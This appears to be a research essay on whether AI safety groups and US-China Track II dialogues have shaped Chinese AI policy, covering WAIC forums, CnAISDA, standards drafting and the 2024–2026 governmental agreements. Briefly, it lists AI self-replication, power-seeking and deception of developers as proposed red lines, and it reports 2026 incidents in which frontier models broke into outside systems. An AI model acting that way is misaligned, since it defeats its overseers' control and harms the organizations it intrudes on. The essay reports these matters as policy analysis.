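|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a conference | A badge | Very far | The group simply registered, or the host wanted more foreign guests |
| Speaking | Twenty minutes and a small risk of embarrassment | Far, unless drafters are listening | The speaker is famous, or already agrees with the host |
| Hosting an official side forum | A room and the use of the conference's name | Far, though the group picks the subject and speakers | The host has a program to fill, and the group does the work |
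| A seat on an expert committee | Regular attention and usually an early look at drafts | Near | The committee admits most qualified applicants, or wants a balanced list |
| A drafting credit on a standard | A share of the credit and perhaps of the wording | At the text | The group ran tests or came to meetings but changed nothing |

The rank of the official a group meets is a poor guide to the group's influence. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Very few people who worry about AI get such a meeting. But the official account doesn't reveal which risks they discussed, and Shanghai's leaders would have benefited from a Nobel laureate's visit whatever he said. An engineer who edits a TC260 standard has far less power than Chen, but could change a clause soon after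 a meeting.

### The World AI Conference

WAIC gives out a lot of the more easily granted kinds of access. In 2025 it had more than 100 smaller forums, and Concordia AI counted 16 of them on AI safety and governance, one more than in 2024. Concordia hosted a forum in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A place on the program shows that the organizers tolerate a group and trust it to run an event, but this is also true of the hosts of the other safety forums.

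Concordia AI's forum has drawn more impressive guests. In 2024 it brought together Gao Wen, Zhou Bowen, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Linghan, who leads one of the two teams of scholars drafting a national AI law. In 2025 Concordia added a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the five partners that later joined it in Munich. Zhou and Xue Lan spoke at the 2026 forum, which also included Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations, according to Concordia AI. Its subjects included open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and global governance.

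These names show that Concordia can gather people who advise Chinese officials, which is hard for a small independent group, but they don't show that it told those people anything new. Gao had published on the danger of losing control of AI three years before he appeared at the forum.

Most of the main conference documents came out too early to reflect what people said at that year's forums. In 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai, the day before the conference opened. Xi spoke on the first morning, July 17, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). If a forum was persuasive, its influence would have to appear in the following year's documents.

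The best place to look for such a delayed effect is the 2025 conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for shared platforms for safety testing, exchange of information about threats, and emergency response. Concordia AI's 2024 forum had covered testing and international cooperation, but this is weak evidence of influence because almost any international plan for AI safety would mention both. Xi had also called for emergency response systems in April 2025, before the plan came out. Even if the plan had borrowed a clause from the forum, it would not have mattered much, because the plan was issued under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and Concordia noted that no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

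Summaries of the plan also differ by author. Concordia's newsletter highlights the safety provisions, as its readers would expect. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) gives much of its space to open sharing of technology, "bold experimentation" and wider adoption. Someone who read only the newsletter could easily overestimate how much safety advocates shaped the plan.

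Open-weight models are a clearer test of influence, because Bengio, a prominent guest, disagreed with his hosts about them. He has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. In February 2025, Fu Ying publicly disputed this, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Bengio still gave a keynote at WAIC that July and spoke at Concordia's forum a year later, but Xi promoted open-source AI again in his 2026 speech. Bengio may have influenced some details, since the 2025 plan proposed safety guidelines for open-source communities, but his repeated appearances evidently didn't change the main policy.

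Another part of Xi's speech pleased safety researchers. One of them joked at the conference that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", Paul Triolo reported for Asia Society. Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) specifically about AI. But Xi had already warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. Arcesati also doubted that Chinese leaders shared foreign safety researchers' worry. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, to include people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

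In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group offered an explanation that doesn't involve safety groups. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing has stronger diplomatic reasons to discuss those dangers. Safety groups could still have supplied some of the language, but their presence at WAIC is not evidence that they did.

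Visitors to the same conference also disagreed about how much had changed. Triolo thought the speech meant China's safety community "should now be taken seriously". Alvin Wang Graylin, also writing for Asia Society, reported that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information, and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far. Both could be right, since Triolo was describing the speech and the growing network of institutions that test models. Graylin's contacts are probably the better guide for a group hoping to change a rule, because they are closer to the people who write the rules.

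### How a group of experts built CnAISDA

CnAISDA is a harder case because its founders got the state's support for a new national body, which is much more than a conference slot. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines how they got it, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents.

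The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, and several Chinese experts began to want one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panelists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. The next month, the party's Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system, which some people took as a sign that the leadership would approve of an institute. Rival groups then set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's official one.

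The people who prevailed were already well connected. Andrew Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi had praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan had chaired an advisory committee for the science ministry, and his institute at Tsinghua co-hosted CnAISDA's launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Five months earlier, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had shown a slide at the United Nations with a version of CnAISDA's name. Fu Ying announced in Paris that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of other countries' institutes, although its website didn't mention her.

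CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among the rivals. Besides Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, it includes an industrial development center under MIIT that has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may provide administrative support, or argue for development in a network with many advocates of safety.

They conclude that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The way CnAISDA was set up supports this. In June 2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. A body meant mainly to supervise Chinese developers would need inspectors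 and a Chinese-language website.

The founders probably influenced policy to some extent by getting CnAISDA created, but ten jurisdictions had launched such institutes by the time of the Paris summit, so China would likely have produced a counterpart without them. They have a better claim to having influenced its emphasis on extreme risks. France and India announced their counterparts in January 2025 without discussing AI that might be hard to control. In its launch document, CnAISDA asked for warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which a group with other interests might have left out. However, this was CnAISDA's own proposal, so it shows what the government was willing to let its representatives say abroad, not what the government had decided to do at home.

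### The test in July 2025, and after

Singer and colleagues called that July's WAIC an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with the risks of the most advanced AI and whether concrete commitments would follow.

Little changed on the first point. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference for the second year in a row and said that humans should always control AI, but the published summary of his speech closely resembled the 2024 summary. CnAISDA did become more prominent, organizing the first main session at WAIC to focus on safety. At that session, an official from a center of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) became the first to confirm publicly that CnAISDA had government support, and the head of CAICT warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The warning matters more than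 most conference remarks because CAICT tests models and helps write standards. However, CAICT is also a member of CnAISDA and may have held this view before joining.

Voluntary commitments did follow. The AIIA had released a set of safety commitments with 17 signatories in December 2024, and a revised version came out at CnAISDA's session. The first five commitments were the same. The sixth now included preventing unspecified "frontier" risks and no longer mentioned AI agents or robots. A new seventh commitment was to take part in global dialogues on safety, which is what one would expect if CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad.

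Even the number of signatories is uncertain. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined the original 17, but AI Frontiers found that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was missing from the second round. The total of 22 may therefore include companies that never signed the revised text. The site that lists the signatories also describes 43 safety practices, but too generally to show what any one company does.

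So CnAISDA gained visibility at WAIC but showed only weak signs of domestic influence. Before the conference, Singer and colleagues had seen one hopeful sign in Xi's April 2025 call for AI risk monitoring and emergency response, and suggested that CnAISDA's founders might be influencing the leadership. TC260 took up the call that September in an emergency guide, the first to follow Xi's speech. But Concordia AI reported that the guide did not cover loss of control, the founders' main concern, so any influence they had on the speech did not get that concern into the guide.

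CnAISDA returned to WAIC in 2026, holding a closed-door evening session on advanced AI and critical infrastructure on July 18. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that Yao warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", and that other speakers presented safety tests and a scale for rating how mature a developer's safety work is. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. The account mentions no Chinese officials in the audience and no policy decision.

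Its members could still gain influence through their own work, and Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps has the best chance because it is so good at testing models. But Triolo found little public evidence that it has the legal power to see other companies' models before release, or that its test results automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. He still considers China's safety institutions far stronger than they were in early 2025. Geopolitechs was more skeptical in 2025, writing that much of the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking.

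### Committee seats

A committee seat brings an organization closer to the text of a standard, but it can be easy to get. On March 20, 2026, TC260 invited organizations to join its new working group on AI security. Applicants had to be legal persons registered in China, work in a related field and accept the committee's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the working group was on the program with eight others at TC260's "Standards Week" in Zhuhai, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

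A Beijing company that works on AI safety would probably qualify for membership, but a foreign foundation with no Chinese legal entity would not, however good its ideas. Membership therefore shows that an organization was eligible and interested, and is better evidence of its legal status than of its influence. The chair is a more selective post, but TC260 gave it to Zhou Bowen, who already ran a government-backed laboratory.

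MIIT fills its own AI standards committee by invitation. Under its plan, the ministry will invite an "authoritative expert" as chair, experts from research institutes as vice-chairs, and members from companies, universities, associations and other bodies. CAICT provides the secretariat. A seat there is harder to get than one open to applicants, but a ministry that picks its own advisers will tend to pick people whose views it already knows and likes.

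Concordia's post as deputy chief expert on an AIIA safety committee is more promising evidence, because the AIIA produces texts that companies sign. An assessor could ask what Concordia proposed for the commitments and compare it with the 2025 revision. The revision left frontier risks undefined, while Concordia's framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, released the same month, set detailed thresholds, so the revision doesn't look like a safety group's first choice. Concordia might have argued for definitions and lost, or the companies might have refused to sign anything more specific. In either case, the post would have given Concordia real access but little influence.

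### Drafting credits

The foreword of a Chinese standard commonly lists the organizations and people that drafted it. This list is the closest thing to a public record of who helped write the standard, and it is better evidence of influence than a conference invitation. But it doesn't show who wrote which clause, who only reviewed a draft, or whose suggestions the others rejected.

The World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report about AI standards, has a similar list of contributors. It includes Alibaba, Baidu, an electric utility, a television company and the Shanghai arms of the foreign firms Nokia and TÜV SÜD. The list is ordered by organization name, so a high position doesn't indicate influence. Counting names would also be misleading. The carmaker Changan has four people on the list and Huawei has one, but that doesn't mean Changan has four times as much influence on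 AI standards.

Standards also differ in importance. Industry associations can issue "group standards", which carry much less authority than national ones. One proposed group standard, for "intelligent AI safety control systems", had a complete draft less than three weeks after its drafting team was formed in November 2024. The official drafting note lists only one drafting organization, the technology company that proposed the standard. The association overseeing the standard promotes sales to the United Nations. The company can truthfully say that it drafted an AI safety standard, but the credit shows only that it proposed one and found an association to sponsor it.

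The value of a drafting credit also depends on what the standard covers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft national standard on labeling data for generative AI, notes that the draft treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. A group that wanted to prevent loss of control of AI could hardly present a credit on that standard to donors as progress.

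Companies dominate the drafting of AI standards in China. Junhua Zhu, in a 2024 study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, found that China's AI standardization follows an "enterprise-led and state-guided pattern". A large AI company's name on a standard is therefore unsurprising. An independent safety group's name would be more notable, and would at least show that the lead drafters were willing to work with the group in public.

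It is not clear whether any independent safety group has a drafting credit on a national AI standard. Tse has said that Concordia takes part in national standards committees. The lists of recent work in its autumn 2025 and spring 2026 newsletters include no drafting credit, but this is only weak evidence that it has none. The way to find out is to search the forewords of the relevant standards for Concordia's Chinese name, 安远AI, and for its registered legal name, which may be different. Searches for Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT should be separate, because a credit for either would not show that an independent group had taken part.

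If a group has a drafting credit, the next step is to ask for its written comments and compare them with successive drafts. If a foreword listed 30 organizations and only three of them had changed a disputed clause, one picked at random would have a 10% chance of being among the three. A dated comment proposing a change that appears in the next draft would raise that chance far more than a second or third credit would.

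### Which came first, the agreement or the invitation?

Officials may give experts any of these forms of access because the experts agree with them. A ministry that has already decided to regulate AI agents will look for experts who favor regulating them. The experts then speak at its events and join its committees, and the regulation that follows looks like their achievement.

The order of events can help show whether a conference brought a concern into Chinese policy. At WAIC in July 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. Concordia AI noted that Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before. But Zheng had briefed the Politburo in April, so the leadership may have heard the warning before the conference audience did.

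CnAISDA's founders were also prominent before it existed, so their later access is poor evidence of what CnAISDA did for them. A fairer test would be whether any of its less famous members joined a committee or briefed a ministry for the first time after February 2025.

Invitations can also be rewards. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the company releasing its R1 model in January 2025. Few organizations in Chinese AI have had better access, but the model's success is enough to explain it. DeepSeek may have used the meetings to ask for something, but the invitations alone don't show whether it did or what it got.

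Hosts also use invitations to improve their image, and this is probably their main motive for inviting safety groups. A forum with Bengio on the program helps WAIC look like a serious international conference, and Concordia, as an independent Beijing group, is well placed to persuade him to come. Concordia gets an audience and WAIC gets credibility abroad, without either having to change its views.

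Where a group gets access can help show whether its host mainly wants to impress foreigners. A host with that aim should favor the group at events that foreigners attend and ignore it in meetings about domestic rules. CnAISDA's record mostly fits this pattern so far. Concordia's is mixed, because the WAIC forums have a large foreign audience but the AIIA post is domestic. A request from a Chinese regulator to comment on an unpublished draft would be much better evidence than another forum because no foreign visitor would see it, but it would also be much harder for an outsider to confirm.

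A group invited for display may still have some bargaining power. If WAIC needs well-known foreign guests and the group can bring them, the organizers have a reason to keep it happy. But this power would probably extend only to the conference program, because the CAC doesn't draft regulations around WAIC's needs.

### If an invitation were withdrawn

Concordia has returned to WAIC every year from 2024 to 2026. If the organizers refused it a forum in 2027, that would not prove it had lost influence, though critics would probably conclude that it had. The organizers might have needed the room or become nervous about Concordia's visit to OpenAI. Concordia might also never have had influence, if officials had invited it only for display and then found a better-known host.

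The timing and scope of a refusal would help explain it. If Concordia lost its forum a week after publishing poor safety scores for a Chinese model, the timing would suggest that its access depended on not embarrassing Chinese companies. Its earlier invitations would then be weaker evidence that officials wanted frank advice. If it lost the forum but kept its AIIA post, the problem would more likely be its public profile.

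A group's withdrawal from a committee could help measure its influence if the reason was unrelated to policy. Suppose a registration problem kept a group off a standards committee for a year, while the committee's other members and its instructions stayed the same. If the drafts still included the kind of clause the group favors, the group was probably not necessary for getting such clauses included. If the clauses disappeared and then returned when the group did, that would be good evidence that the group had influenced the drafts. The comparison fails when officials exclude a group because they dislike its ideas, since they could remove the clauses for the same reason.

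Outsiders would also have to know that a group had withdrawn. DeepSeek could have been absent from the second round of commitments because it refused to sign, because nobody asked it to, or because its paperwork was late. A name missing from a list of speakers or drafters is just as ambiguous, and both the host and the absent group may prefer not to clarify the reason.

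## Did foreign dialogues and summits change what China did?

Chinese experts and officials also meet foreigners at unofficial dialogues and international summits, and some organizers say these meetings have changed government policy. Their strongest example is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks probably helped prepare the agreement. But American officials had also negotiated over it for more than a year, and it committed China to something it was apparently going to do anyway.

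### The main unofficial channels

The longest-running channel is the Track II dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the early rounds. Their article *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020) says the first round took place in Beijing in October 2019, the second in Munich in February 2020, and the third online. By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. China-US Focus reports that most participants in Track II talks on AI work on foreign policy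 or military affairs, and few come from the AI industry.

The meetings are private, but the two sides have published some joint work, including a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. It is unclear how much they agreed on. More than a year later, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two sides had not finalized a mutually agreed glossary. Both accounts could be right if the glossary records how each side uses a term without settling on one definition. China Daily reported that Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who worked on the glossary, told an audience that the point was partly "understanding why we define things differently".

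The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan have taken part, and the group publishes a short joint statement after each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, it proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers about any of this.

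That list resembles the sentence on loss of control in TC260's first framework, which came out six months later. But TC260's February 2024 document had already covered several of the same dangers. The statement's most plausible contribution to the framework is therefore the reference to seeking power, though that idea was common long before the statement.

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a scientific exchange on AI safety with more than 100 researchers, including some from Chinese and American institutions. The exchange led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Because the list covers research rather than regulation, any influence it had in China would be expected to appear in Chinese science funders' calls for proposals. But a new grant program on monitoring AI agents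 would not be strong evidence of that influence, because funders everywhere had reason to start one.

### From Seoul to the AIIA

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One was Zhipu, a developer in Beijing. In December the AIIA issued safety commitments of its own, with 17 Chinese signatories. It is easy to take the second text for a Chinese version of the first, and they do overlap:

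| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Internal governance, with assigned roles and enough resources | A safety team and a system for managing risks |
| Testing | Assess risks before and during training and before release; use red teams, who attack a model to find its flaws | Test models for safety, including with red teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect data, and secure software and hardware |
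| Transparency | Report publicly on how the company is carrying out its commitments | Disclose safety practices and make models more transparent |
| Research | Study the risks that frontier AI poses to society | Study the safety of frontier systems, including agents and robots |
| Severe risks | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and don't develop or release a model that can't be kept below them | No equivalent |

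The matching items are weak evidence of borrowing, because they were common by then and the AIIA could have written most of them without reading the Seoul text. American companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to use red teams, protect model weights, report on their models' limits and study risks to society. The CAC already required a safety assessment before companies launched a generative AI service.

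The Seoul commitments are most distinctive in the last row of the table. Companies that signed them agreed that there were models they would not build, and that they would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The AIIA asked its members for neither. If it worked from the Seoul text, it left out the most demanding commitments.

The AIIA had also considered a signed pledge before the Seoul summit. Its committee on online content drafted one for companies in 2019, five years earlier. The timing is slightly better evidence of a link, because the AIIA issued its commitments seven months after Seoul and two months before the Paris summit, where Chinese participants would want something to show. But that would suggest only that the summits gave the AIIA a reason to have a pledge, not that its content came from them.

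Zhipu, CAICT or Concordia could have brought the idea from Seoul to China. Zhipu signed both texts. CAICT manages the AIIA and follows foreign AI policy as part of its job. Concordia has held a post on an AIIA safety committee and knows the Seoul commitments well. None of them seems to have said publicly who wrote the first draft. Britain and South Korea could also claim some credit, since they had persuaded the companies to sign in Seoul.

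Most likely, the Seoul summit made it normal for leading AI companies to sign safety pledges, and the AIIA then wrote one its members would find easy to sign. An early draft of the AIIA pledge would help test this. If it contained thresholds that companies later removed, someone had tried and failed to adopt the full Seoul commitments. If it never contained thresholds, the drafters may have wanted only a pledge.

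### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

People connected to the Brookings and Tsinghua talks differ in how much credit they give the talks for the presidents' agreement. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said at a public event two months later that the talks had found agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches and that the two presidents had "endorsed this principle" (transcript in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired American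 general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, made the strongest claim. He said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject.

The talks' funder, Minderoo founder Andrew Forrest, said at the same event as Kahl that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The dates make this unlikely. The glossary came out in August 2024, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials must have started by the autumn of 2023. The work on definitions could still have helped, since it began before the glossary came out.

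Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, mainly credits governments for the statement. He calls Track II talks "valuable" but does not connect them to it. He says that Beijing is habitually suspicious of American proposals to reduce risks, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing meant breaking with Russia. He had reasons to emphasize the role of governments, since he was responsible for the negotiation and was arguing for more official talks. Still, a former American official has little reason to avoid crediting a think tank, so the fact that he doesn't is slight evidence against the stronger claims about Track II's influence.

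Washington also had its own position long before the statement. In 2022 the Pentagon publicly committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American arms control official urged China and Russia to make the same promise. In October 2024 Biden repeated the rule in a national security memorandum, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. So American negotiators already had the principle without Brookings's help and needed to know whether China would accept it.

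The unofficial talks could have made a difference here. By November 2023, China was showing signs of being receptive to renouncing AI control of nuclear weapons, and experts thought this could become a key point of agreement, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). People who had spent four years discussing the subject with Chinese experts were well placed to know whether China was receptive. Kahl had also been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, so he could easily have told the negotiators what he was hearing. If the negotiators chose this issue because of such advice, the dialogue influenced the agreement by influencing Washington. That is more plausible than American academics having persuaded Xi.

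Track II has worked this way before. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that after China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used unofficial dialogues to float ideas for resuming them, then took those ideas into formal negotiations. In 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Beran's account is better evidence than the claims about nuclear weapons because it comes from an official who used the channel and can say what passed through it. Her account also limits the credit due to the organizers, because they provided a venue for ideas that came from the government.

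Participants' claims are also weak evidence because a long dialogue produces many ideas and people remember the one that succeeded. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who was at the first round, told the Brookings audience that the experts had also explored how weapons identify targets, whether they comply with international law, and how to train and test military systems. None of these topics had led to a statement by the two presidents. Suppose a dialogue discusses ten sensible ideas, and governments had a 10% chance of adopting each one anyway. The chance that they adopt at least one is then about 65%, even if the dialogue has no influence.

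Xiao claimed less than Kahl did. Xiao said the talks had met their original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Xiao's account may understate the result, because Chinese participants have more reason than Americans to avoid claiming that a foreign dialogue influenced their government.

The statement probably changed little about what either military did. Sullivan told reporters at the time that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement also included no way to check compliance. Its main value may have been as a precedent, which Sullivan later called "a breaking of the seal" in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).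 The unofficial talks therefore had some influence, though probably a small one, on what China was willing to say in the statement.

### The government talks of 2026

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned quickly to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former White House official, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor preparation. Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been talking for more than four years, but whatever understanding their experts had reached did not give the officials a common agenda.

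At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to try again. The first dialogue took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to an announcement by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The Track II dialogues had mostly brought together security experts and scientists, so their participants may not have had close contacts among the officials who ended up in charge.

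Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the United Nations Security Council for something similar on September 23. Bessent and He had met earlier that week, so the American proposal probably came before Amodei's speech, though Amodei could have suggested the idea to officials privately.

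The two governments announced the result on September 25 and 26: a dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

Since then there have been more announcements but few details:

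- On November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).
- A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.
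- On November 19, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

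By early December there seemed to be no public confirmation that the November round had taken place.

Several groups had already proposed parts of this package. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published in January 2024, recommended sharing information about AI incidents and near misses. Concordia and its partners had held workshops on early warning and crisis coordination in Shanghai and Munich. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins and New America, told NPR that several Track II discussions in China in the summer of 2026 had been "very substantive".

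None of these people or groups appears to have said that their work led to the official talks, and no official has publicly said so either. Bessent gave the speech on November 10 at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. That would have been a natural occasion to thank them for the idea, but according to the report of the speech, Bessent credited Trump with directing the dialogue.

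An incident channel is also easy to think of. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and rival powers have copied it many times. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at the same September summit to strengthen crisis communications between their militaries. Officials who were already working on military crisis communications could have thought of an AI incident channel without outside help.

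The details of the channel will be easier to trace to a source than the idea of having one. At some point the governments may publish which incidents call for an alert, who receives it and how soon. The organizers of the Munich workshop will have a good claim to have shaped the channel if the list of incidents matches an unusual one from the workshop, but probably not if the channel is only a phone number at each country's trade ministry.

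### Persuasion, self-interest and shared events

When China's position moves closer to a dialogue's recommendations, the dialogue may have persuaded it, China may have wanted the same thing for its own reasons, or China and the other country may have reacted to the same events. Each explanation implies a different pattern of who changes position, when, and on which issues.

If a dialogue persuaded people, those who attended should change their views before comparable people who didn't. Some of those changes should also put Beijing at a disadvantage. The nuclear statement partly fits, because it set China apart from Russia on a point Russia cared about, and no dramatic incident involving AI and nuclear weapons explains its timing. But ordinary bargaining could also explain the statement, since American officials had pressed for the promise and Biden wanted an agreement before leaving office.

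If China was acting in its own interest, it would accept the parts of a foreign proposal that bring it status or require little of it, and drop the rest. The AIIA's commitments fit this well. So does Beijing's support for CnAISDA, which copied the idea of a safety institute from Britain but not the British institute's power to test models. Foreign meetings could still have mattered. Singer and colleagues argue that including prominent Chinese experts in the Bletchley Park summit and in a 2023 statement on extinction risk made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China. A government that wants a role in international talks also needs experts who can speak for it. If they are right, the summit's organizers influenced China in a way that comparing texts could not detect.

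If shared events were responsible, both governments should move at about the same time, and so should people who never attended a dialogue. Shared events are the best explanation for what happened in 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts that, besides the OpenAI and Moonshot incidents that summer, models from Anthropic and Google also broke into outside organizations' systems. Officials in both capitals could read about these incidents in the news.

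The unofficial talks also don't explain the change between 2024 and 2026 well, because they were going on throughout. In Geneva, Chinese officials had dismissed the danger of runaway AI. Two years later, their government agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. The models had changed most in the meantime. The effect of the meetings could have built up slowly, and Hass says that progress in the Brookings talks comes in sudden steps after long periods with none. But a slow build-up doesn't by itself explain why the step came when it did, and the incidents already explain that.

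Participants' own accounts are useful evidence of what Chinese experts think, but they too describe people who were worried by the same things, rather than one side persuading the other. Shanahan told NPR that Chinese experts had recently begun to say AI was "too important not to have these dialogues", even though they felt they were behind. The report connects this shift to advancing technology and clearer risks, not to anything the Americans had said. Sacks described a sense of "shared vulnerability".

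Chinese participants could also have influenced the Americans. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy observed that Chinese experts were developing a more concrete idea of "meaningful human control", while the Americans in the dialogue did not use the term. A year later, Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The Chinese participants probably didn't change the Americans' minds, because Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. But they could claim to have done so, with about as good a case as some Western groups have for claiming to have influenced China.

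Events don't fully determine how governments respond, so the dialogues could still have affected the form of the 2026 agreements. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings talks, argued on Brookings' podcast that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" and rely on outsiders to explore options for them. Governments also keep "total deniability" about the results. This deniability makes unofficial talks useful to officials, but it also lets a government take an idea from them without ever saying where it came from.

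Before the next crisis, dialogue participants could also write sealed lists of what they expect the two governments to agree on, and scientists and officials who don't attend the dialogues could do the same. If the participants' lists proved much more accurate, that would show that they understood both governments well, but not that either government had listened to them.

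## What have studies of environmental groups in China been able to show?

Environmental groups have tried to change Chinese policy since the early 1990s, under the same party-state that AI groups now face. Researchers have had some success in tracing where environmental policies came from, but much less in determining whether a particular group changed the outcome.

### Emissions trading

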